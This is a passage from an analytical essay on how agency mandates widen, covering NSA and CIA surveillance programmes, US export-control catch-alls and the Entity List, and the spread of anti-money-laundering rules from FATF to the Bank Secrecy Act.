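MINARET ended the same year. A new NSA director, General Lew Allen, stopped sending out the reports in August 1973 and asked the other agencies to justify their lists. In October the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, told him that the lists were of "questionable legality". The Justice Department had only just learned of them, after asking about electronic surveillance in a criminal case. Allen agreed to stop targeting Americans by name, but said that the NSA would still pass on what it picked up about them while collecting foreign intelligence. SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975, when Church's investigators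 were already at work.

Congress responded to these disclosures by creating permanent intelligence committees, in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The act left most collection abroad to the president.

### Cryptography papers

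The NSA was plainly acting for itself when it tried to influence academic research on codes. Until the 1970s, almost no one else in the United States worked on the subject. Then university researchers began to publish strong new methods, including public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. The agency feared that foreign governments would use these methods and become harder to spy on.

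In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that publishing cryptography research might break arms export rules. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. In 1978 the government, at the NSA's urging, imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them by the computer scientist George Davida, but withdrew them after protests. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then argued his case publicly and raised the possibility of a law to restrict publication. At his request, the American Council on Education, a universities' association, convened a study group in 1980. The group rejected compulsory controls. In 1981 it recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them, and that the agency be allowed to request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

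Some researchers sent the NSA their papers, but the arrangement gradually faded. In 1984 Ronald Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting sensitive but unclassified government computer systems. Companies and civil libertarians objected to a spy agency's involvement in civilian computing, and in 1987 Congress gave responsibility for civilian government systems to the National Bureau of Standards, a technical agency in the Commerce Department. The NSA had much less success with mathematicians and companies than it had had in collecting telegrams, probably because the people affected knew what it was doing and could complain.

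### From warrantless collection to "relevant" records

Soon after the attacks of September 2001, CIA director George Tenet asked the NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, on behalf of Vice President Dick Cheney, whether the NSA could do more. Hayden said it could not under its existing authority. Tenet then asked what he could do with more authority, and Hayden drew up a list that shaped much of the order President George W. Bush signed on 4 October. The order let the NSA intercept some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the warrants the 1978 act required, and collect records of Americans' telephone calls and internet messages in bulk.

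Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2004 that part of the NSA's surveillance programme was unlawful, and several senior officials prepared to resign. Bush changed the programme, and the administration began to move the collection to a new legal basis. The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005. Congress authorised much of this interception in 2007 and 2008, provided the targets were foreigners abroad.

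The administration relied on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act to collect the telephone records. This section allowed the FBI to obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that the whole collection was relevant because a few of the country's calls would connect terrorists, and the NSA could find those calls only by searching all the records. The same reasoning would cover almost any large database. The special court accepted the argument in May 2006, in an order that did not explain why.

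Judges also limited how NSA analysts could search the records, and the agency broke those limits for almost three years. It was supposed to check incoming records only against telephone numbers it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In early 2009 it told the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on its list had met that standard.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders. A judge of the special court wrote a full opinion explaining why the records were relevant only after the leak. That year Schneier described two schools of thought about the agency. One held that the NSA had exceeded its limits, and the other that politicians had set those limits too wide. He thought both were partly right. He quoted Hayden as saying that he would play "to the very edges" of whatever box he was given. He also quoted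 reports that investigators of drugs, money laundering and copyright infringement wanted the NSA's data and complained that the agency often turned them down because their cases were not important enough.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorised the bulk programme. The government argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing the law, but the judges replied that Congress could not approve an interpretation that many members had no real chance to learn about. That June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under section 215. The act left the records with the telephone companies and required the government to request them using specific search terms.

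### The episodes compared

| Episode | Type of widening | Who pressed first | Legal route | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA's predecessor gains its own spies and analysts, 1946 | New powers | Its director | Executive directive, then the 1947 act | No |
| Covert action, 1947–48 | New powers | Cabinet members and the State Department | Secret directives | No, but Congress regulated it from 1974 |
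| CIA mail opening, 1950s–1973 | New people covered | The CIA | None | Yes, 1973 |
| NSA searches of telegrams for named Americans, from the 1960s | New purpose for information | Agencies that supplied names | Reinterpretation | Yes, by 1975 |
| Operation CHAOS, 1967–74 | New people covered | President Johnson | Reinterpretation | Yes, 1974 |
| Protesters on NSA watch lists, 1967–73 | New people covered | The Defense Department | Reinterpretation | Yes, 1973 |
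| NSA monitoring of drug calls, 1970–73 | New subject matter | The narcotics bureau | Reinterpretation | Yes, by the NSA |
| Huston Plan, 1970 | New powers | The White House | Presidential approval | Yes, within days |
| Review of cryptography papers, 1981 | New people covered | The NSA | Voluntary agreement | Lapsed |
| Warrantless collection, 2001 | New powers | The White House | Presidential order, then the 2007 and 2008 acts | Only in part |
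| Bulk phone records under section 215, 2006 | New powers | The administration | Reinterpretation, with a secret court's approval | Yes, 2015 |

Presidents, their aides or their cabinets were the first to press for a wider mandate in five of the eleven episodes, and the CIA or NSA itself was first in three. In the other three, the pressure came first from other agencies that wanted information they could not easily or lawfully collect themselves. The usual principal-agent argument leaves out these customer agencies. Some of the classifications are debatable, especially for 2001, when Hayden supplied the list, and a simple count gives a burglary plan that lasted a few days the same weight as decades of covert action. Still, it would be hard to reclassify the episodes so that the CIA or NSA started most of them.

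None of the eleven expansions began with a vote in Congress. The three that lasted longest were aimed mainly at foreigners, and Congress later wrote all three into law. Most of those aimed at Americans ended, some after a decade or more. Several ended in 1973 and 1974, before the public knew about them, after new directors had taken over and the Watergate investigations had made exposure more likely.

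That record of reversals probably makes the agencies look easier to correct than they are. Secret programmes usually become known through a leak or an inquiry, which often ends them too, so programmes that have stayed secret are missing from the table. The table also omits most requests that an agency quietly refused, which would count in its favour. Even for known episodes, the person who first pressed for the expansion may not appear in the files. State Department historians who collected the papers on the origins of covert action found them fragmentary, and thought officials may often have deliberately written down very little.

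## How export controls grew through catch-all clauses

Presidents used a vague clause about "other functions and duties" to assign covert operations to the CIA without asking Congress. American export controls contain clauses that officials deliberately made open-ended, so they are a good test of whether loose wording widens a mandate more than an agency's own ambition does. The agency involved is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses.

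Congress gave these controls a broad mandate from the start. The Export Control Act of 1949 let the president restrict exports of any goods or technical data for reasons of national security, foreign policy or domestic supply. By that standard, most of the later growth is not mission creep, because officials were using more of the authority they already had. The limits that changed were in the regulations, which BIS and its predecessors wrote themselves. From 2001 to 2018 the controls had no current statute of their own because Congress had let it expire, and presidents kept the regulations in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year.

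### Lists and the gaps they leave

List-based control applies only to items named on a published list. The Commerce Control List describes its items mostly by technical thresholds. Suppose it had an entry for vacuum pumps that move more than 50 litres of gas a second. An exporter with a 60-litre pump would find the entry, see why the government controls the pump, and check whether that reason applies to the buyer's country. If it did, and no exception fit, the exporter would apply for a licence. BIS sends applications to the Defense, Energy and State departments, each of which makes a recommendation, and disagreements go to more senior officials. An exporter with a 45-litre pump could ship it without applying for a licence.

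A weapons programme could therefore buy two of the smaller pumps. Sellers can work around a threshold too. After BIS restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia designed versions for China that fell just below one of the limits, and BIS had to rewrite the limits a year later. Unlisted items also make up more than 95% of American exports, according to *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official.

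A catch-all clause extends control to unlisted items when their use or user looks dangerous, so it relies on exporters to notice risks that officials did not foresee when they wrote the list. The exporter of the 45-litre pump, for example, needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the pump is for a nuclear weapons programme. Nilsson's example of a warning sign is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. The same departments then review the application, but they look less at the pump than at the buyer's record, whether the pump suits its stated purpose, and how likely someone is to divert it. Many of these clauses apply only to certain destinations.

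### From weapons of mass destruction to armies and spies

The United States adopted a catch-all for nuclear uses in the early 1980s. President George H. W. Bush extended the idea to chemical and biological weapons and missiles in December 1990 through the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Officials had found that Iraq was making such weapons with simple equipment that no list covered. The initiative also barred Americans from knowingly helping such weapons programmes, even with goods from other countries. According to Nilsson, it was partly meant to offset the freeing of trade at the end of the Cold War by letting the government still stop the few dangerous sales.

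In June 2007 BIS applied the approach to conventional forces. Exporters needed a licence to send certain items to China if they knew the items were for a military use, so the rule depended on both a list of items and the buyer's purpose. BIS extended the rule to Russia and Venezuela in 2014.

In April 2020, BIS expanded the rule to cover any sale of the listed items to a military user in China, whatever the item was for, and added more than a dozen categories of goods (Federal Register, 2020). It also broadened the definition of "use", which had required six activities together, from operating an item to refurbishing it, so that any one of them was enough. BIS had been receiving only two or three applications a year under the rule and expected few more, because exporters assumed it would refuse them. Licence counts are therefore a poor guide to how much trade such a rule prevents. The expansion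 would also have done little for an agency that wanted more work to justify a larger budget.

In a 2018 law, Congress told the president to control what Americans do to help foreign military intelligence services. The law's list of activities for the Commerce Department to license did not mention those services. In *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied instead on a clause that allows "any other action" needed to carry out the law, unless another law forbids it.

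BIS then added section 744.22 to its regulations, which requires a licence to send any item under BIS's jurisdiction, listed or not, to military intelligence bodies in China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries. BIS reasoned that controls on people's services would achieve little without matching controls on goods, and that the military rule was too narrow because it covered only listed items. Although the 2018 law gave BIS general authority over goods, BIS had used an instruction about services as a reason to regulate every kind of product. In the same document, it exempted any activity by Americans that the Energy, State or Treasury departments already regulated. James Q. Wilson would have recognised this way of taking on new work without starting a dispute with other departments.

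### Foreign factories and letters to chipmakers

The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or software. For decades it mattered mainly to specialists. In spring 2020, as the American government tried to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, the law firm Hughes Hubbard noted reports, in *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on U.S. Exports to China, Russia and Venezuela*, that a cabinet meeting had agreed to tighten the rule. That May BIS applied it to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools, so a factory in Taiwan could need an American licence to sell to a customer in China. In 2022 BIS used versions of the rule against Russia and against Chinese buyers of advanced chips.

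An is-informed letter is a Commerce Department notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letters began as a service to exporters, who had complained that they could not tell which buyers worried the government. Nilsson describes officials replying to a company's question about a particular transaction.

In August 2022, US officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to any customer in China or Russia. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia had warned investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales. AMD, a rival chipmaker, received a similar order. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022), such letters were rare, and their legal basis in this case was the military end-use rule.

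Most of the Chinese customers were ordinary companies, but the government argued that somebody might divert the chips to the armed forces. On that basis, it used a rule about military users to stop sales to an entire country. BIS issued general rules on advanced chips about six weeks later, so the letters were an early version of a regulation. It sent Nvidia another letter in April 2025 about the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, but in August the administration agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Collecting revenue is a new purpose for an export licence, and it came from the White House. The AI company Anthropic received a letter of this kind in June 2026.

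### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. BIS created it in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction. In 2008 it broadened the grounds for listing to include any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy, and it has since listed Chinese police bodies and surveillance companies over the repression of Uyghurs.

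The Belfer Center's *United States Entity List* counted nearly 1,200 listed organisations by 2020, grouping subsidiaries under their parent companies. BIS had added 832 of them in the previous ten years. The typical target changed from a missile or aerospace business to a maker of chips or surveillance equipment. *Cumulative Entity List entries by country of origin* (2023), a research note from the bank MUFG, included subsidiaries and counted nearly 2,500 by July 2023. The sanctions data company Kharon reported more than 3,400 in September 2025. These totals use different methods, so comparing them does not give a reliable growth rate. Annual additions are easier to compare, and BIS made 463 in 2022 and 465 in 2023.

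A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one. Because one department can keep a name on the list indefinitely, the list tends to grow even if nobody on the committee wants a longer one.

The grounds for listing can also be thin. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms to the Entity List. It cited a significant risk of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips, but did not say that any had been diverted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

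### The European version

The European Union has had a catch-all since 1995. The current version, Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, covers unlisted items for three purposes: weapons of mass destruction and missiles, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported without permission. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. In the United States, the exporter's knowledge is enough to trigger the licence requirement.

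Article 5, added in 2021, covers unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights abuses. In 2016 the European Commission had proposed broader catch-alls for human rights abuses and terrorism. Several governments and exporters objected that companies could not judge such risks, and after nearly five years of negotiation the final clause covered only surveillance technology.

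The EU text gives governments less discretion than the American one, but Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines, after long pressure from the United States. The measure bound only Dutch exporters, whereas a BIS rule can apply to factories around the world.

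### When the controls shrank

Export controls have also contracted, sometimes sharply. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their control lists through CoCom, a committee in which any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members closed it in March 1994, after the bloc had collapsed. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, leaves licensing decisions to each country. By Nilsson's figures, American officials processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Catch-alls grew during the same years, so a history of them alone would make it seem that export controls expanded overall in the 1990s.

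Encryption is the clearest case of officials giving up control over a technology they still thought dangerous. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. That year President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which at first let companies export stronger products only if they planned to give the government a way to recover the keys. The FBI and the National Security Agency wanted to keep strict limits. But software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, bills to loosen the limits were gaining support in Congress, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that restrictions on source code violated freedom of speech. In January 2000 the administration allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most customers after a one-time review.

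The move to the Commerce Department had widened that department's mandate even as the controls became looser. The 2020 military rule reversed some of this loosening by restoring a licence requirement for mass-market encryption products sold to military buyers in China, Russia and Venezuela.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, was much shorter-lived. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and would have controlled some AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the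 rule only in November 2026, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The document that removed those provisions also added new ones. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

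The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, to stop those firms from buying through subsidiaries. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, cite an estimate that it affected 20,000 companies in China alone. China retaliated. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in October, BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. It has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, a step that DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents as part of the trade truce. China secured a suspension that American exporters and courts had not, though the rule could return in a few weeks.

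### The argument over catch-alls

Officials defend catch-alls mainly because buyers adapt. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to revise the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company changed its name. A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip may also rent the same chip in another country over the internet, and BIS justified its November 2026 rule as a way to stop that. If officials had to propose every restriction in public, buyers could stockpile goods before it took effect.

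Critics reply that companies cannot plan around rules whose limits they learn from a letter. When the government sent Nvidia its letter in 2022, it gave no assurance that it would grant any licences. Morrison Foerster calls some of the statements in the 2026 rule "contestable", because BIS takes positions on whether existing data centre arrangements were already lawful. Data centres that already provide the restricted computing have 90 days to obtain a licence.

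Export controls also get little outside review. The 2018 law exempts them from the usual duty to consult the public and from the ordinary route for challenging regulations in court, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron* therefore helps exporters less than it helps most other regulated companies.

The evasion argument is strong for a particular shipment to a suspicious buyer, when delay could defeat the purpose of the control, but weaker for a ban on selling a whole line of products to a country. BIS might still have to impose such a ban quickly, but it could publish its reasons and invite comments soon afterwards, as it did with the rules of 2021 and 2026.

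### Wording or ambition

Open wording alone did not keep controls growing after 2018, although the law stayed just as open. Koren and Spicher found that BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It then added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, cited reports that BIS had refused to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Warren was attacking the administration, but the dates in her letter match the gap in listings. The administration wanted a truce with China and could slow the listings without changing the law.

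Ambition does not explain the record well either. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, shows that BIS grew from 403 funded posts in 2013 to 585 in 2024. More than half of the new posts went to an office that protects American communications networks from foreign suppliers, which the GAO calls a mission distinct from export control. Enforcement gained 76 posts. The office that writes export rules and reviews licences grew only from 217 to 218 posts, although its work had increased greatly. A regulator can gain power without gaining staff, so these figures are not decisive, and the origins of particular rules are better evidence.

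| Change | Who seems to have pressed first | New regulation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, 1990 | The White House | Yes |
| First is-informed letters | Exporters | No |
| Foreign direct product rule for Huawei, 2020 | The cabinet, according to reports | Yes |
| All goods for military intelligence bodies, 2021 | Congress for services, BIS for goods | Yes |
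| Letters to Nvidia and AMD, 2022 | Unclear | No |
| Remote access to chips, 2026 | The Treasury and the National Security Council | Yes |

The last entry rests on a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), in which BIS made the unusual admission that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies. An agency competing for authority would hardly advertise that others had written its regulations, though BIS may have wanted someone else to take the blame for an unpopular rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, which is another reason to look for its origins in politics.

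In four of the six cases, the existing catch-alls were not broad enough, so BIS issued a new regulation. A catch-all leaves the range of items open but lists fairly specific purposes, and most of the growth since 1990 has been in purposes. The specific wording did little to restrain BIS, which could replace it without a vote in Congress. In the EU, where a change needs the agreement of governments and the European Parliament, a proposal for broader catch-alls took years and was narrowed considerably. Who must consent to a rewrite therefore seems to matter more than how open the clause is. One comparison between two systems cannot prove this, particularly because the United States sees itself as China's main rival and would probably have wanted wider controls under any law.

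Internal files would be better evidence. The law's wording was the limit if eager officials often gave up a control because government lawyers told them it was not allowed, but not if the lawyers nearly always found a way. Drafts that BIS staff wrote before any president or legislator showed interest would point to ambition. Researchers would also need a full list of is-informed letters, including those that officials considered but did not send. BIS does not publish one, and the public learned of the 2022 letters to chipmakers only because the companies had to warn their shareholders.

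## How anti-money-laundering rules spread beyond drug money

A mandate might widen because an agency did well at its first task and governments want the same success elsewhere. Anti-money-laundering rules are a good test of this explanation because governments have extended them from drug money to almost every profitable crime, then to terrorism and weapons programmes, and researchers have tried to measure what they achieve. The rules have also narrowed sharply at least once, in the United States in 2025.

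Money laundering means disguising the profits of crime as legitimate income. Laws against it cover the profits of certain crimes, called predicate offences. If a government adds tax evasion to the list, the checks that banks designed to catch drug money also apply to tax evaders' money, with no need for a redesign.

### From drug money to a permanent mandate

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. Its purpose, according to FATF's official history, *30 Years* (2019), was to stem the flow of money from drug trafficking. The leaders asked the 16-member body to study laundering methods, review what governments were already doing and propose further measures by April 1990. This request appeared in the drugs section of their statement, but it covered money laundering in general. FATF's later expansion therefore looks like a smaller departure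 from its written mandate than from its founders' purpose.

In 1990 the task force issued 40 Recommendations, which asked countries to make it a crime to launder drug money and to consider covering other serious crimes. In 1996 it made covering other serious crimes the standard, according to *FATF*, a summary by Belgium's financial intelligence unit, CTIF-CFI. A 2003 revision extended banks' duties to casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants. A 2012 revision added serious tax crimes to the predicate offences, the crimes that produce the laundered money.

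The Financial Action Task Force added terrorist financing to its mandate within two months of the attacks of September 2001. In 2012 it added the financing of weapons of mass destruction, with Iran and North Korea in mind. In 2018 and 2019 it extended the rules to companies that exchange or hold virtual assets such as Bitcoin.

According to the official history, the FATF's "success as an anti-money laundering standard-setting body" led to the 2001 expansion. The history describes this success as governments adopting the standards and submitting to checks, but does not show that drug traffickers had become poorer or found it harder to hide their money.

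Until 2019 the task force's mandate expired on a set date unless governments renewed it, which they did every time. In 2016 the task force began reviewing its 2012–2020 mandate to strengthen its "institutional basis, governance and legal status", as FATF (2019) told the G20 group of large economies. A FATF speech then urged ministers to make the mandate open-ended and to meet every four years to discuss its work. In April 2019 the ministers agreed to drop the expiry date but chose to meet every two years.

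The task force seems to have sought its own permanence, as Downs would have expected, but it is hard to separate the agent from its principals because the president who speaks for it is a government official on a short term and its members decide by consensus. FATF's *Mandate* (2019) also lets the members add new tasks if the task force has something particular to contribute and does not duplicate work done elsewhere, which is close to Wilson's advice to agency heads.

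### Rules without a treaty

The mandate states that it is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The task force cannot fine a country or order a bank to do anything. It relies on peer review, in which officials from several countries read another country's laws, visit the country, and interview its police, prosecutors and banks. They rate its laws against each recommendation and judge separately how well the system works. The members discuss the officials' report before the task force publishes it.

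Countries that do badly can end up on a public list. The first list, in June 2000, named 15 "non-cooperative" places, including Israel and Russia, both of which later joined the task force. The task force now has a grey list of countries that have promised to fix their weaknesses and a black list of those it considers most dangerous. FATF's *Annual Report 2018-2019* records five additions and one removal that year.

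Private banks make the lists effective. A bank in London or New York does not have to stop dealing with a grey-listed country, but it may demand more paperwork, charge more or leave. Local banks and businesses then press their government to change the law. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That figure may overstate the effect, because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors.

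The structure of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) makes it easy to widen the rules. By 2019 it had 38 members, but its network of regional bodies covered 205 countries and territories. When the members rewrote a recommendation, all the others were evaluated against the new text. A government that had changed its laws to avoid a listing over drug money could later be listed over virtual assets, without having voted on either standard. The UN Security Council later made some standards compulsory. In March 2019 it required all countries to criminalise terrorist financing in terms that the FATF's president described as the task force's own principle.

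### The American law

American rules are older and began with a broader purpose. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, because the records and reports were useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory" investigations. Congress was worried about tax evaders with Swiss accounts as well as organised crime. Banks often neglected the reports until 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks.

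Breaking the reporting rules was already an offence, but money laundering itself became a federal crime only with the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. Congress passed the act as part of a large package of drug laws, but from the start it also covered the proceeds of fraud, bribery and many other crimes. The act also made it a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report. In 1990 the Treasury set up the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which now writes the rules under the Bank Secrecy Act and stores the reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*.

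In December 1998 bank regulators proposed that banks work out which transactions were normal for each customer and watch for unusual ones. More than 200,000 people wrote in, nearly all opposed, and the regulators dropped the plan within four months. The Treasury also wanted new powers over foreign banks suspected of laundering. A House committee approved a bill almost unanimously in 2000, but it stalled in the Senate.

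Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the 2001 attacks, gave the Treasury much of what it had asked for. It also required financial firms to run anti-money-laundering programmes and banks to verify their customers' identities. Officials had drafted some of these powers before the attacks, so this part of the expansion fits the view that agencies press for wider mandates and get them in a crisis, although members of Congress had been pressing for the powers too.

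*Mission Creep in National Security Law* (Baldwin and Koslosky, 2012) uses Title III as an example of anti-terrorism law that spreads to ordinary crime, and calls for judges to oversee how the government uses the information it obtains. In 2003 the FBI used one of Title III's provisions to obtain financial records in a corruption case involving a Las Vegas strip-club owner and local politicians. Some members of Congress protested that they had meant the provision to be used against terrorists, but its text also covered money laundering, so the FBI was acting within the power Congress had written.

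Congress has since loosened the boundary further. A 2017 law, quoted in a proposed rule in the Federal Register, says "illicit finance" includes any other form of illicit financing "as defined by the President".

### The $10,000 threshold

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to the GAO.

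Consumer prices were about 8.2 times as high in October 2026 as in February 1972, which shows how far the threshold has moved in practice. *The Consumer Price Index for February 1972* (1972), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives an index of 123.8, with the 1967 average set at 100. The bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2026) gives 337.5 for October 2026, on a newer scale with the 1982–84 average set at 100. Its *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2001) gives the July 2001 price level on both scales, as 531.6 on the old and 177.5 on the new, so one point on the new scale equals about 2.995 on the old. The February 1972 figure is therefore about 41.3 on the new scale.

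| Date | Sum with the buying power of $10,000 in February 1972 | Value of a $10,000 deposit in February 1972 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| February 1972 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| July 2001 | $43,000 | $2,300 |
| October 2026 | $82,000 | $1,200 |

Adjusted for inflation, the government now collects reports on transactions about an eighth as large as those it chose to cover in 1972. This change happened without a legislative vote, and no official had to propose it. The number of cash reports has risen by about 62% since 2002, and the GAO thinks inflation may be part of the reason. The increase would probably have been larger if people had not been switching to cards and electronic payments.

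Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025. They and other firms also filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, which they must send when they suspect a crime. These totals come from a letter by Republican congressmen French Hill and Warren Davidson, which the law firm Orrick (2026) summarises. It also cites a GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of the cash reports.

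The low threshold produces suspicious activity reports as well. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony to Congress from the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) says that one of the most common reasons for filing one is that a transaction fell below $10,000. The 1986 ban on splitting deposits makes a sum just under the limit look suspicious, so banks can end up reporting customers on either side of it. Terrorism accounted for 0.013% of the reasons given. Those reports may still be useful, but they are a tiny part of a system that Congress expanded in the name of fighting terrorism.

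The national threshold was still $10,000 as of July 2026, the date of the latest available account. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers of both parties at the time that the Treasury might raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A House bill that would raise the threshold to $30,000 has been in committee since January 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025).

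The one deliberate recent change lowered the reporting threshold. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in some areas along the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It raised the threshold to $1,000 that September, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025), and kept it there the following March in its *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026).

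### What the rules achieve

The harshest well-known estimate of the rules' effectiveness comes from *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), by the New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol. Pol combined published figures that put criminals' earnings at about $3 trillion a year, government recoveries at about $3 billion and firms' compliance spending at about $300 billion. On those figures, governments recover about 0.1% of criminal proceeds, and compliance costs about a hundred times what they recover.

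All three numbers are uncertain because nobody can count criminal income directly, many countries keep poor records of what they seize, and the cost figures draw on surveys by a company that sells compliance services. But the basic finding would hold even if the errors were quite large. If criminals earned half as much as Pol assumed and governments recovered ten times as much, the share would still be only 2%. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calculated that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014.

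The cost estimate is easier to dispute. Congress's auditors examined eleven American banks in 2020 and found that compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at the smallest and less than 1% at the largest, which is a real but manageable cost.

A more basic objection is that confiscation is not the rules' only aim. They might also deter crime, or help the police catch people they would otherwise miss. Michael Levi and Peter Reuter reviewed the evidence in *Money Laundering* (2006) and concluded that the rules had helped in some investigations, but fewer than supporters had hoped. They found little sign of a large effect on crime. Effective rules should also raise the price that criminals pay launderers, but the data were too thin to show whether this had happened.

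Jason Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson tested one of the most important rules, which requires anyone who sets up a company for a client to find out who the client is. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), they posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries, asking for an anonymous company. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had faced the most pressure from the task force, followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Pressure therefore seems to change behaviour, at least in answering emails, but the countries that applied it did not hold their own firms to the same standard.

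Official evaluations mostly measure whether the rules exist. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that most did much worse at implementing them. Levi and Reuter, with Terence Halliday, studied its country evaluations and found that they used little crime data. When FinCEN (2026) proposed reforming the compliance programmes that American firms must run, it acknowledged that the existing rules "do not provide standards for program effectiveness".

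The best evidence in defence of the rules comes from investigators. The criminal branch of the IRS, the American tax agency, says it uses Bank Secrecy Act reports in nearly all its investigations. Between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years, the cases that used them had a 98% conviction rate and produced more than $450 million in forfeitures and nearly $500 million in restitution. But firms file tens of millions of reports a year, so many suspects will have one on file whether or not it helped to catch them. Forfeitures and restitution together come to about $317 million a year, or roughly $12 for each report firms filed in 2025. That leaves out what other agencies recover and any crime the rules prevent, so the true return is higher, though nobody knows by how much.

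Governments extended anti-money-laundering rules to cover terrorism, weapons and virtual assets without good evidence on whether the rules had reduced the drug trade. Proven success therefore does not explain the expansion, though the data are too poor to show that the rules failed.

### The cost to charities

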